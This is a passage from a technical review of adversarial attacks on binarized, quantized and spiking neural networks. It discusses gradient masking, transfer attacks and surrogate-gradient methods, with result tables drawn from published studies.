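The success of a transfer attack also depends on the substitute network. Adversarial examples transferred easily among the seven binarized networks but poorly from the full-precision network to the binarized ones, so a transfer test with a full-precision substitute would make binarized networks look safer than they are.

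### Which differences survive

No binarized network of practical size resists L-infinity attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Gupta and Ajanthan trained binarized networks on that dataset without adversarial examples, and rescaled PGD reduced the accuracy of every one to below 0.5%.

Under the L2 norm, some fully binarized networks keep a small advantage. At a budget of about 0.47, rescaled PGD left fully binarized versions of ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 with 2.3%, 3.7% and 6.7% accuracy, while the full-precision versions kept about 0.1%. The fully binarized VGG-16 had no such advantage, and neither did networks with binary weights alone. Even this small advantage may come from a weakness in the attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a ResNet-18 with binary weights kept 6.8% accuracy with one way of choosing the attack's scale and 0.3% with the other.

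Adversarial training reverses the comparison, making full-precision networks more robust than those with binary weights. Gupta and Ajanthan trained ResNet-18 networks against PGD on CIFAR-10. Under the strongest attack on each network, the full-precision version had 47.2% accuracy, while three versions with binary weights had between 39.3% and 42.1%.

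## Does reducing precision to a few bits help?

Quantization rounds a network's numbers, which normally take up 32 bits each, to a small set of evenly spaced levels. With k bits there are 2ᵏ levels, and a common way to round a value x between 0 and 1 is

$$Q_k(x) = \frac{\operatorname{round}\big((2^k-1)\,x\big)}{2^k-1}.$$

Networks with 2 to 8 bits usually lose less clean accuracy than one-bit networks, so they are easier to compare fairly with a full-precision baseline.

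Engineers can round the weights, the activations or the input. Rounding the weights changes them slightly, and the network responds to small changes in the input much as before. Rounding the activations or the input applies a step function, which might remove the attacker's change but can also mask the gradient, as the sign function does.

Suppose a network rounds its activations to 3 bits, so the levels are 1/7 (about 0.143) apart. If an attacker moves an activation from 0.15 to 0.17, the change disappears, because both values round to 0.143. If the attacker moves it from 0.20 to 0.22, it crosses the midpoint between two levels, and the rounded value jumps from 0.143 to 0.286, which makes the change of 0.02 about seven times larger.

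These two effects support opposite predictions about robustness. If activations fall evenly between the levels, a change of 0.02 crosses a midpoint about one time in seven. Rounding enlarges the changes that cross and erases the rest, so the average size of the change stays the same. But an attacker can look for changes that cross midpoints.

### How small errors grow

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured which effect wins in a real network. They fed 128 CIFAR-10 images and adversarial versions of them through the first layer of a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with many filters per layer. They then compared the clean activations A with the attacked activations A′ using the relative distance

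$$D = \frac{\|A - A'\|_2}{\|A\|_2}.$$

Rounding to 3 bits reduced this distance for small budgets but increased it for budgets above about 3/255. The distance also grows from layer to layer, so a small perturbation in the image can become large in the later layers, where rounding enlarges it further. Lin and colleagues call this error amplification. In a second network, VGG-16, the amplification was worse with fewer bits.

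Their remedy limits how much each layer can stretch a change. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. For a network made of L layers φ₁ to φ_L,

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{i=1}^{L} \operatorname{Lip}(\varphi_i).$$

If each of 28 layers stretches a change by up to 10%, the bound for the whole network is a factor of about 14. If no layer stretches it at all, the bound is 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm is the largest singular value of W. Lin and colleagues keep it near 1 by adding a penalty to the training loss:

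$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{l}\big\|W_l^\top W_l - I\big\|^2.$$

The table shows percent accuracy for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with and without this penalty (β = 0.001). The attack is one-step FGSM at 8/255, and the bit counts refer to the activations.

| Training | Images | Full precision | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 84.9 |
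| Ordinary | FGSM | 39.3 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| With penalty | Clean | 95.9 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| With penalty | FGSM | 49.1 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 50.4 |

Without the penalty, rounding made the network easier to fool, even at 5 bits, where clean accuracy hardly changed. With the penalty, the quantized networks did slightly better than the full-precision one. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which raised the full-precision network's accuracy by 9.8 points, while rounding added at most another 2.7.

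The advantage nearly disappears against PGD. At 8/255, a network with the penalty and one-bit activations kept 4% accuracy, while an ordinary full-precision network kept 1%. The attack was also fairly weak, with only 10 steps. On CIFAR-10, the defended network did worse than the ordinary one against PGD examples made on a separate VGG-16, with 50% accuracy at 8/255 compared with 64%, although Lin and colleagues say their method consistently improves robustness to transfer attacks.

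Adding the method to PGD adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50%. The method changes both the penalty and the precision, so this result can't show whether rounding helped. Another of their experiments suggests that it didn't. When they trained ResNet-18 networks against PGD without the penalty, the full-precision version kept 50.5% accuracy and a version with 2-bit activations kept 48.9%.

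The same experiment exposed a case of gradient masking. An earlier defence passed activations through tanh, which flattens at both ends, before rounding them. With 2 bits, a network using this defence kept 71.0% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 61.6% under a transfer attack, which should be weaker. The full-precision network kept 65.6% under the transfer attack, so the tanh network was probably less robust.

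*A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) extends the amplification argument to the rounding of weights. The Lipschitz constant of the difference between the original and rounded weights limits how far rounding can shift a layer's output, and computing it requires no test images. However, a small shift only means that the quantized network behaves like the original, so the same adversarial examples fool both.

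### Rounding the input

Rounding the image itself avoids the amplification problem, because the perturbation is still small at that point. The best-known version, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for higher values. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing the pixel to 0.68 doesn't change the code, but changing it to 0.71 turns one more zero into a one. The designers of the encoding wanted to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

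PGD can't change a row of digits in small steps, so the designers built their own attack on the encoded values. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, accuracy under this attack was 50% with thermometer encoding alone and 80% when they also used the attack for adversarial training. The 80% was already doubtful, because examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%, even though the attacker had no access to the encoded network.

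Athalye and colleagues defeated the encoding with BPDA. For digit k of an l-level code, they replaced the sudden step at k/l with a gradual ramp on the backward pass:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\,0),\,1\big).$$

With this gradient, accuracy without adversarial training fell to 1% at half the original budget and to 0% at the full budget. The adversarially trained version's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50% at the same budget, so thermometer encoding had made the network less robust, probably because it had trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one.

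A different attack gave a similar result without using the network's gradients. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, added random noise of various strengths to the test images and recorded the logits that the encoded network produced. They trained four smooth substitute networks to reproduce those logits, then used the substitutes to find adversarial examples. The attack fooled the adversarially trained network on all 100 images they tried. But they set no perturbation budget, and the average L2 distance was 2.79, well above the roughly 1.74 that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. The result confirms that adversarial examples are easy to find despite the encoding, but it doesn't measure robust accuracy at the claimed budget.

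Reducing the number of colour levels, known as bit-depth reduction, does no better. Athalye and colleagues bypassed it with the straight-through estimator, as they had with JPEG compression. Lin and colleagues tested 5-bit colour combined with a smoothing filter. On CIFAR-10, the defended network had 2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 1% for the undefended network.

### Comparing 2-bit and 4-bit networks with a 32-bit baseline

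Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) made one of the cleaner comparisons in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*. They trained the same architecture at several precisions, rounding either the weights alone or the weights and activations together. On CIFAR-10, the 32-bit network had 89% clean accuracy and the 2- to 4-bit networks had 87% or 88%. The table shows percent accuracy under five attacks. FGSM, BIM and SPSA used an L-infinity budget of about 0.03, and the other two searched for a small L2 perturbation.

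| Attack | 32-bit | 2-bit weights | 2-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| BIM | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| SPSA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ZOO | 0 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 73 |

Only ZOO makes quantization look like a strong defence, and only when the activations are rounded. ZOO and SPSA both estimate the gradient from the network's outputs, but in different ways. ZOO changes one pixel at a time by a tiny amount h in each direction and computes

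$$\frac{g(x+he_i) - g(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

where g is the attack's objective and eᵢ picks out pixel i. With rounded activations, the tiny change usually crosses no midpoint and the estimate is zero. When it does cross one, the numerator jumps while h stays tiny, so the estimate is enormous. SPSA changes all the pixels at once in random directions, which copes better with a jagged function, and it reduced every network in the table to zero.

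Results on SVHN were slightly less clear. Under the SPSA attack, networks with rounded activations kept 14% accuracy at 2 bits, 7% at 3 bits and 4% at 4 bits, compared with 1% for the baseline. But the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced all of them to 2% or 3%, so the difference under SPSA probably reflects how difficult the search was for that attack.

### A vote among networks of different precision

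Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, started from the belief that low-precision networks are more robust but less accurate. Their own evidence for this came from FGSM tests on MNIST. To get both robustness and accuracy, they combined one full-precision network with two low-precision ones and took a majority vote. In the CIFAR-10 version, one low-precision network had 4-bit weights and the other 2-bit weights, and both had 2-bit activations. The two extra networks added less than 25% to the memory and computing time.

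On CIFAR-10, every attack except Carlini-Wagner used an L-infinity budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Full-precision network | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 72.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 13.4 | 48.5 |
| FGSM | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| BIM | 12.0 | 24.6 |
| PGD | 10.7 | 13.6 |

Sen and colleagues reported that the average over the four attacks rose by 15.2 points. But an attacker can choose the best attack, and under PGD the gain was only 2.9 points. The other results may also overstate EMPIR's robustness. BIM takes many steps, yet it did less damage to EMPIR than one-step FGSM did. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so it should eventually fool the model on nearly every image, but it ran for only 50 iterations.

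Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the low-precision layers were masking the gradient, but found that the code already used a BPDA-style approximation, so they concentrated on the ensemble as a whole. They averaged the class probabilities of all three networks and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the budget at which EMPIR had reported 13.6%. They didn't report the accuracy of a single full-precision network under the same attack, but the ensemble could beat it by at most 1.5 points.

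### Do attacks transfer between precisions?

An attacker may have a full-precision copy of a network but not the quantized version inside a particular device. Bernhard and colleagues found that adversarial examples made at one precision often failed at another. They suggest that rounding can map the clean and attacked values to the same level, which erases the attack, and that the gradients of the two networks may point in different directions. They trained each network separately, so some of the difference in gradients may be unrelated to precision.

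The protection depended on the attack. Carlini-Wagner examples transferred better when the attacker crafted them to make the substitute network more confident in its wrong answer, but this required a larger perturbation. Bernhard and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knows the chip type could guess its precision and train a similar quantized network.

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, tested transfer attacks on networks small enough for microcontrollers. The attacker, who sees only the predicted class, sends 50,000 images to the 8-bit network, trains a full-precision substitute on the predictions, and runs PGD or FGSM on the substitute with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Collecting the predictions took half an hour to 3.4 hours, depending on the chip. The substitutes matched the CIFAR-10 target's predictions on about 83% of images.

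The table compares this attack with results that Huckelberry and colleagues took from an earlier study of the same kind of network. All figures are percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was about 85% in the substitute tests and 88% in the others.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | 8-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on a substitute | Predicted class | 38.0 | 40.2 |
| FGSM on a substitute | Predicted class | 50.0 | 51.1 |
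| Square Attack, L-infinity | Class scores | 82.3 | 6.1 |
| ZOO | Class scores | 87.5 | 24.7 |
| Boundary | Predicted class | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| GeoDA | Predicted class | 13.0 | 11.0 |

PGD on the substitute lowered accuracy by similar amounts on the 8-bit and 32-bit networks, 47.3 and 44.6 points. On a person-detection task, the drops were 10.4 and 12.1 points. These results don't support Huckelberry and colleagues' conclusion that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. The failure of the two attacks that rely on class scores does seem specific to the 8-bit network, possibly because the network also rounds its scores, which hides small improvements from the attacker.

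Transfer attacks seem to work much better here than in the tests by Bernhard and colleagues, probably because 8-bit rounding is far finer than 2-bit or 4-bit rounding and because the substitute was trained on the target's outputs.

The 8-bit network may still have been somewhat harder to fool. The Boundary Attack reached similar accuracy on both networks, but the reported L-infinity perturbation was 0.08 for the 8-bit network and 0.01 for the 32-bit one. The larger perturbation could reflect real robustness, or the attack's search could have stalled on the step-like function that quantization creates. Running PGD directly on the 8-bit network, with a straight-through gradient, would help distinguish these explanations.

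## Why were spiking networks thought to be robust?

The units of a spiking network communicate through brief pulses, called spikes, that are either present or absent at each moment. Engineers value these networks because a unit does work only when a spike arrives, so special chips can run them on little energy. Firing a spike is a step function, like the rounding in a quantized network, but a spiking network also processes each image over several time steps.

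### One neuron over four time steps

The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps a running total V, its membrane potential:

$$V(t) = \lambda V(t-1) + \sum_i w_i\,x_i(t).$$

Here xᵢ(t) is 1 if input neuron i spikes at time t and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the weight of that connection, and λ is the fraction of V kept from one step to the next. When V reaches a threshold θ, the neuron spikes and V drops, either to zero or by θ. If λ = 1, nothing leaks, and the unit is a plain integrate-and-fire neuron.

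Suppose λ = 0.9, θ = 1, and V drops by θ after a spike. The table shows V before any drop for three constant inputs.

| Time step | Input 0.50 | Input 0.52 | Input 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.01, spike |
| 3 | 1.36, spike | 1.41, spike | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.01, spike |

Raising the input by 0.02 leaves the output unchanged, while raising it by 0.03 doubles the number of spikes.

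### Turning an image into spikes

Rate encoding represents a pixel's brightness by how often the pixel spikes. In the common Poisson version, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every pixel at every time step, and the pixel spikes if its brightness is higher than that number. Direct encoding feeds the exact pixel value into the first layer at every step, without random draws, and that layer's neurons produce the first spikes. In first-spike encoding, brighter pixels spike earlier.

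One of the two main ways to train a spiking network is conversion, which starts from a trained conventional network with ReLU units. These units pass positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The software copies the weights and sets each layer's threshold to the largest input the layer receives on training images. Over enough time steps, often 2,000 or more, each neuron's spike rate approximates the original ReLU unit's output.

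The other route is backpropagation through time, which treats the time steps as extra layers and sends the gradient back through all of them. In place of a spike's derivative, training uses a smooth substitute called a surrogate gradient. Kundu, Pedram and Beerel (2021), in *HIRE-SNN*, use a triangle centred on the threshold:

$$\gamma\,\max\big(0,\;1-|V/\theta-1|\big),$$

where γ sets its height. Many researchers combine the two routes, converting a network first and then training it briefly with surrogate gradients, which cuts the number of time steps needed.

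### The first comparisons

*Is Spiking Secure?* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2019) attacked a spiking network and a conventional one with the same number of layers and neurons. The spiking network had 96.2% accuracy on clean MNIST images, and the conventional one had 97.1%. The attack used no gradient. It tested how raising or lowering each pixel in a small window affected the class probabilities, changed the ten most useful pixels, and repeated this until a measure of visible change passed a limit.

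Marchisio and colleagues report the attack on a single image, a 5 that the attacker wanted the networks to classify as a 3. With a window of 5 by 5 pixels, the attack succeeded against the conventional network after 14 rounds but never against the spiking network. With a window of 7 by 7, it succeeded against the conventional network at a visible change of 21.2 and against the spiking network at only 10.9. In the next round, the spiking network classified the image as a 5 again. The researchers took this erratic behaviour as a sign of robustness to targeted attacks, but an attacker would keep the image from the successful round.

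In *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks*, Sharmin, Panda and colleagues (2019) moved to CIFAR-10 and a nine-layer convolutional network. To get a gradient, they loaded the spiking network's weights into a conventional network and attacked that with FGSM and iterated versions of two to seven steps. Under white-box FGSM at 8/255, the conventional network lost 27.8 points of accuracy, a spiking network trained with spikes lost 35.5, and one converted from a conventional network lost 43.5. The spiking networks did better under transfer attacks and one type of targeted attack. Sharmin and colleagues suggested that randomness in the spikes might explain the transfer results.

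### The claim of inherent robustness

A year later, *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020) made the best-known claim that spiking networks are robust. The experiments used Poisson encoding, and the attacks used surrogate gradients computed through the spiking networks themselves. Converted networks were no more robust than conventional ones, so the claim covers only networks trained further with surrogate gradients.

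Kundu and colleagues then asked whether spiking networks keep this advantage with direct encoding, which needs only 6 to 10 time steps instead of 100 or 200. Both groups compared each spiking network with a conventional one of the same architecture under 7-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent for the networks trained with surrogate gradients.

| Encoding | Network | Dataset | White-box, conventional | White-box, spiking | Transfer, conventional | Transfer, spiking |
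|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | VGG-5 | CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Poisson | ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 41.5 | 46.5 |
| Poisson | VGG-11 | CIFAR-100 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 | 16.5 |
| Direct | VGG-5 | CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Direct | ResNet-12 | CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Direct | VGG-11 | CIFAR-100 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 15.3 | 6.2 |
| Direct | ResNet-12 | CIFAR-100 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

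The spiking network is ahead in five of six comparisons with Poisson encoding but behind in six of eight with direct encoding. Even when it is ahead under white-box attack, the gap is only two or three points, and the attack has almost completely defeated both networks.

The transfer columns also measure different things. The 2020 experiments attacked every network with examples made on a conventional network, which is a closer match to the conventional target than to the spiking one. Kundu and colleagues made the examples on a second copy of each target, so they attacked spiking networks with examples made on spiking networks. When Sharmin and colleagues made the VGG-5 examples on a spiking network, the spiking target led the conventional one by 3.2 points.

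Kundu and colleagues then proposed a training method that shows the network an image for half the time steps, shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and shows the altered image for the other half. Accuracy under white-box PGD attack rose by 3.5 to 4.7 points and exceeded the conventional network's in three of four cases. Replacing the shifts with random noise of similar size gave no noticeable improvement. The method is a light form of adversarial training, which the conventional baselines didn't receive, so the gain isn't inherent robustness. The trained networks passed the five usual checks for gradient masking, but this is only weak evidence that their gradients were sound.

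### What each feature would have to do

Discrete input would protect a network if the clean and altered images produced nearly the same spikes. If an attacker brightens a mid-grey pixel by 8/255, from 0.50 to 0.53, the expected number of spikes over 100 steps of Poisson encoding rises from 50 to 53, while the actual count varies randomly by about 5 either way. This noise hides the change to any one pixel, but not the combined effect of changing thousands of pixels.

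Using fewer time steps makes the encoding coarser and noisier. In the 2020 experiments, cutting them from 150 to 50 raised VGG-5's accuracy under transferred FGSM by about 5 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Kundu and colleagues found no such gain with direct encoding, so the benefit seems to come from the noisy input rather than from the smaller number of steps.

To protect the network, the leak would have to drain the attacker's extra charge before that charge triggers a spike. After ten steps, 90% of a charge remains if λ = 0.99 and 60% if λ = 0.95. But an altered image adds the extra charge again at every step, and the leak drains the useful signal just as fast. Sharmin and colleagues still measured a gain of 3 to 6 points under transfer attacks when they lowered λ to 0.95. In a small test with direct encoding, Kundu and colleagues found that the leak reduced the perturbation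 only within a certain range of values.

A threshold helps if most neurons stay too far from it for a small change to push them across. Raising θ from 1 to 1.1 would protect the neuron traced above but leave another neuron, with an input of 0.57, just short of a spike at the second step. When Kundu and colleagues kept thresholds and leaks at their initial values during ordinary training, VGG-5's accuracy fell from 5.3% to 4.5% under white-box PGD but rose from 6.7% to 8.8% under transferred PGD.

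Sharmin and colleagues gave more direct evidence that spiking neurons shrink perturbations. They passed a clean image and its adversarial version through one layer of neurons. Spiking neurons reduced the L2 distance between the two from 0.6 to 0.3, while ReLU units left it at 0.6. This distance is absolute, so if the spiking neurons also weakened the image, the perturbation may not have shrunk relative to it. Kundu and colleagues compared spikes for a clean and an attacked image throughout VGG-5, and the difference did not shrink consistently from layer to layer.

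For sparse activity to make a spiking network robust, it would have to leave a perturbation few paths through the network, but an attacker can also try to make silent neurons fire. Directly encoded networks produce fewer spikes in total than rate-encoded ones, yet they were mostly easier to fool than conventional networks. Kundu and colleagues reconcile this with the sparsity theory by counting spikes per time step, because direct encoding produces more of them in each step. This preserves the correlation between sparsity and robustness but doesn't show that sparsity causes robustness.

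Spike timing could help if small changes in brightness moved a spike by less than one time step. But a neuron that spikes only once has no later spikes to correct a mistake. *Spike timing reshapes robustness against attacks in spiking neural networks* (2023) compares Poisson, direct, synchronized-rate and first-spike encoding on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For converted networks, its white-box attacks use the gradient of the original conventional network. That network has no spike times, so the attacks are close to transfer attacks and are weak evidence of whether spike timing can withstand an attack aimed at it.

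### Other architectures under the same attacks

Tan, Elovici and Binder (2019), in *Exploring the Back Alleys*, compared a ResNet-18 with several unusual networks. Two were spiking networks, one with two layers and the other with three convolutional layers. Both were trained by spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which adjusts a connection according to the order in which its two neurons fire. The other unusual networks were binarized or had random binary activations.

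For the spiking networks, Tan and colleagues used a straight-through gradient and built class scores from spike times or membrane potentials. BIM ran for 100 steps with a budget of 32/255, and the other attacks had no fixed budget. The table gives each attack's success rate on MNIST, as a percentage of the images that the network had classified correctly.

| Network | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary |
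|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Spiking, convolutional | 12 | 62 | 100 |
| Spiking, two layers | 29 | 42 | 100 |
| Binarized, deterministic | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Binarized, random | 59 | 30 | 4 |
| Random binary activations (LeNet) | 83 | 78 | 0.3 |

The spiking networks look robust only against attacks that use gradients, which is a familiar sign of gradient masking. The random networks show the reverse, because the gradient-free Boundary Attack relies on consistent outputs to follow the boundary between two classes. Carlini-Wagner fooled the deterministic binarized network with perturbations whose average size rounds to zero, which suggests a fault in the experiment.

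The Boundary Attack needed larger changes on the spiking networks than on ResNet-18, by a factor of about 8 for the convolutional network and 2.5 for the two-layer one. These factors may overstate the difference. On CIFAR-10, the attack's perturbations for the two-layer network were about 31 times as large as those from Carlini-Wagner, which needed slightly smaller perturbations for this network than for ResNet-18. Under Carlini-Wagner, the convolutional spiking network still required perturbations about seven times as large as ResNet-18 did. But it classified only 39% of clean images correctly, compared with 84% for ResNet-18, so the two networks are not closely matched.

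### Shallow networks, short attacks and a borrowed gradient

| Study | Largest spiking network | Gradient for the attack | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchisio and colleagues | Four layers | None | About 20 |
| Sharmin and colleagues, 2019 | VGG-9 | Conventional copy with the same weights | 1 to 7 |
| Sharmin and colleagues, 2020 | ResNet-20 | Surrogate | 1 or 7 |
| Kundu and colleagues | ResNet-12 | Surrogate | 1 or 7 |
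| Tan and colleagues | Three layers | Straight-through | 100 (BIM) |

Some of the most favourable results come from very shallow networks. With direct encoding on CIFAR-10, the five-layer spiking VGG-5 was more robust than its conventional counterpart, but the spiking ResNet-12 was less robust than its counterpart.

Seven steps were also too few. When Kundu and colleagues attacked one of their noise-trained networks with more steps, its accuracy kept falling until about 40. Extra steps made little difference in the 2019 experiments, but Sharmin and colleagues had set the step size by dividing the budget by the number of steps. The attack could then move a pixel to the edge of the budget only if every step went in the same direction, which left no steps to correct a mistake.

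Researchers choose a surrogate gradient because it trains a network well, but that doesn't guarantee it leads to the nearest adversarial example. The 2020 attack reused the training surrogate, treated the random input as a smooth average, and computed each gradient from a single random spike train instead of averaging over many.

The results suggest that the surrogate gradient weakened the attack. PGD examples made on a conventional VGG-5 reduced the spiking network's accuracy to 9.7%, while examples made on a second spiking network, which should have been a closer match, reduced it only to 17.0%. In the 2019 study, which took the gradient from a conventional copy of the spiking network, examples made on spiking networks were stronger. The two studies used different networks and training, but this reversal is what one would expect from a weakened attack.

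## How much robustness do spiking networks keep when the attack has a better gradient?

An attacker can replace the derivative of a spike with any smooth function, not just the surrogate gradient used to train the network. Recent attacks on spiking networks have improved largely by choosing this function better, and several networks that looked robust have turned out not to be.

### Seven surrogates on the same networks

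Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of surrogate gradient matters in *Attacking the Spike*. They attacked three undefended networks with Auto-PGD, the self-tuning version of PGD in AutoAttack, and varied only the surrogate. The networks were a VGG-16 converted from a conventional network, a VGG-16 trained with spikes, and a SEW-ResNet-18, which is a spiking version of the usual residual network. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, as a percentage of 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly.

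| Surrogate | VGG-16, converted | VGG-16, trained with spikes | SEW-ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.1 | 94.6 | 92.3 |
| Triangle | 93.5 | 89.9 | 93.0 |
| Gaussian | 93.1 | 90.6 | 92.2 |
| Rectangle | 90.2 | 75.1 | 85.1 |
| Sigmoid | 41.7 | 78.8 | 64.3 |
| Fast sigmoid | 83.5 | 17.4 | 83.0 |
| Piecewise exponential | 21.8 | 19.6 | 85.9 |

The VGG-16 trained with spikes seems to resist more than four in five attacks when the attack computes its gradient with the fast sigmoid, but it resists only about one in twenty when the attack uses the arctangent. On CIFAR-100, a budget five times as large raised the fast sigmoid attack's success rate only from 17.8% to 19.7%, which is a familiar sign of a weak attack.

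The shapes of the curves may explain some of these differences. At a distance of 1 from the threshold, the arctangent surrogate has dropped to 9% of its peak, but the sigmoid is still at 79%. The sigmoid therefore gives neurons that are far from firing almost as much weight as neurons about to fire, which probably makes the gradient less precise. But no shape is best everywhere. The piecewise exponential did badly on both VGG-16 networks but better than any other surrogate on ImageNet.

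Networks trained to resist attack are just as sensitive to the choice of surrogate gradient. Xu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 using Kundu and colleagues' method, which slightly alters each image halfway through its presentation. Auto-PGD fooled the network on 26.2% of images with the worst surrogate and 95.9% with the best. The training method's own surrogate reached 68.0%, so an attacker who reused it would have missed much of the network's weakness.

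### Fitting the gradient to the network

No single surrogate gradient is always best, so Xu and colleagues built an attack that tries several at each step and keeps the one that raises the loss most. They report that it succeeds up to three times as often as Auto-PGD against pairs of adversarially trained spiking networks. An attack counted as a success only if it fooled both networks in the pair, so the threefold figure doesn't measure how much robustness a single network loses.

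Other attacks change how the gradient passes through time. Rate gradient approximation (RGA) differentiates the loss with respect to each neuron's average firing rate. This avoids following every spike, but it ignores timing, so it cannot distinguish spike trains with the same number of spikes. A later method, HART, combines rate and timing information.

Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, considered an attacker who has a network's weights but doesn't know its training surrogate, which a finished network no longer needs. Their potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG) takes its width from the network itself:

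$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{(u-\theta-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here u is the membrane potential, θ the threshold and σ the standard deviation of the potentials. The curve widens to cover the potentials when they are widely spread. Most neurons are below the threshold and would dominate the gradient without the shift b, which is set to 0.5σ.

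On an undefended ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, PDSG raised the success rate of one-step FGSM at 8/255 from 52.4% to 79.6%. It made almost no difference to PGD, which already succeeded 99.8% of the time with the training surrogate. A better gradient mattered more after adversarial training, when PGD succeeded on 28.2% of images with the training surrogate, 46.5% with RGA, 59.6% with HART and 62.2% with PDSG.

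This ranking did not hold in longer attacks. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and both RGA and PDSG did worse than the training surrogate. They point out that the earlier comparisons used only 10 steps of PGD, which favours a gradient that raises the loss quickly and then stalls. The networks also differed between the studies, so the number of steps may not fully explain the different results.

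### Giving every neuron its own surrogate

Wang and colleagues started from a trade-off in the shape of the surrogate. A tall, narrow curve is closer to the true derivative of a step than a low, wide one, but it gives fewer neurons a useful gradient because it is almost zero for any neuron that isn't very near its threshold.

They measure the loss of gradient with a quantity G. Take a surrogate g whose total area is 1, and a neuron whose potential is a distance x from its threshold. Then

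$$G(x) = \int_{-x}^{x} g(t)\,dt.$$

This is the share of the curve's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does. It is 0 for a neuron exactly at the threshold and approaches 1 when the neuron is so far out that almost no gradient is left. For the arctangent surrogate with sharpness α,

$$g(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\big(1+(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha x)^2\big)}, \qquad G(x) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\big).$$

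The table works out G for two neurons and two values of α.

| Distance from threshold | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

No single α works well for both neurons. With α = 2, the curve is much wider than necessary for the nearer neuron, and with α = 20, the further neuron gets almost no gradient.

The solution is to choose a limit A for the average of G and make each neuron's surrogate as sharp as the limit allows:

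$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{\mathbb{E}|u|},$$

where u is now the neuron's potential minus its threshold, and ω is the distance at which G reaches A when α = 1. The rule works because G is concave, meaning that its curve flattens as x grows. The average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average, so the average of G can't exceed A. With A = 0.87, ω is about 3.1 for the arctangent. A neuron that is typically 0.1 from its threshold gets a sharpness of about 31, and one that is typically 1 away gets about 3.

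A neuron's potential changes as the attack alters the image, so the method keeps running averages. At step k,

$$M_k = \beta M_{k-1} + (1-\beta)|u_k|, \qquad D_k = \beta D_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\big||u_k| - M_k\big|, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\omega}{M_k + \gamma D_k}.$$

M tracks the typical distance from the threshold, and D tracks how much that distance varies. The D term makes the surrogate a little wider for neurons whose distance varies a lot. Wang and colleagues call this the Adaptive Sharpness Surrogate Gradient (ASSG). It computes a separate α for every neuron, time step and image, and the attacker tunes A for each network. ASSG takes about 36% more time and 43% more memory than the training surrogate.

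### An optimizer for unreliable gradients

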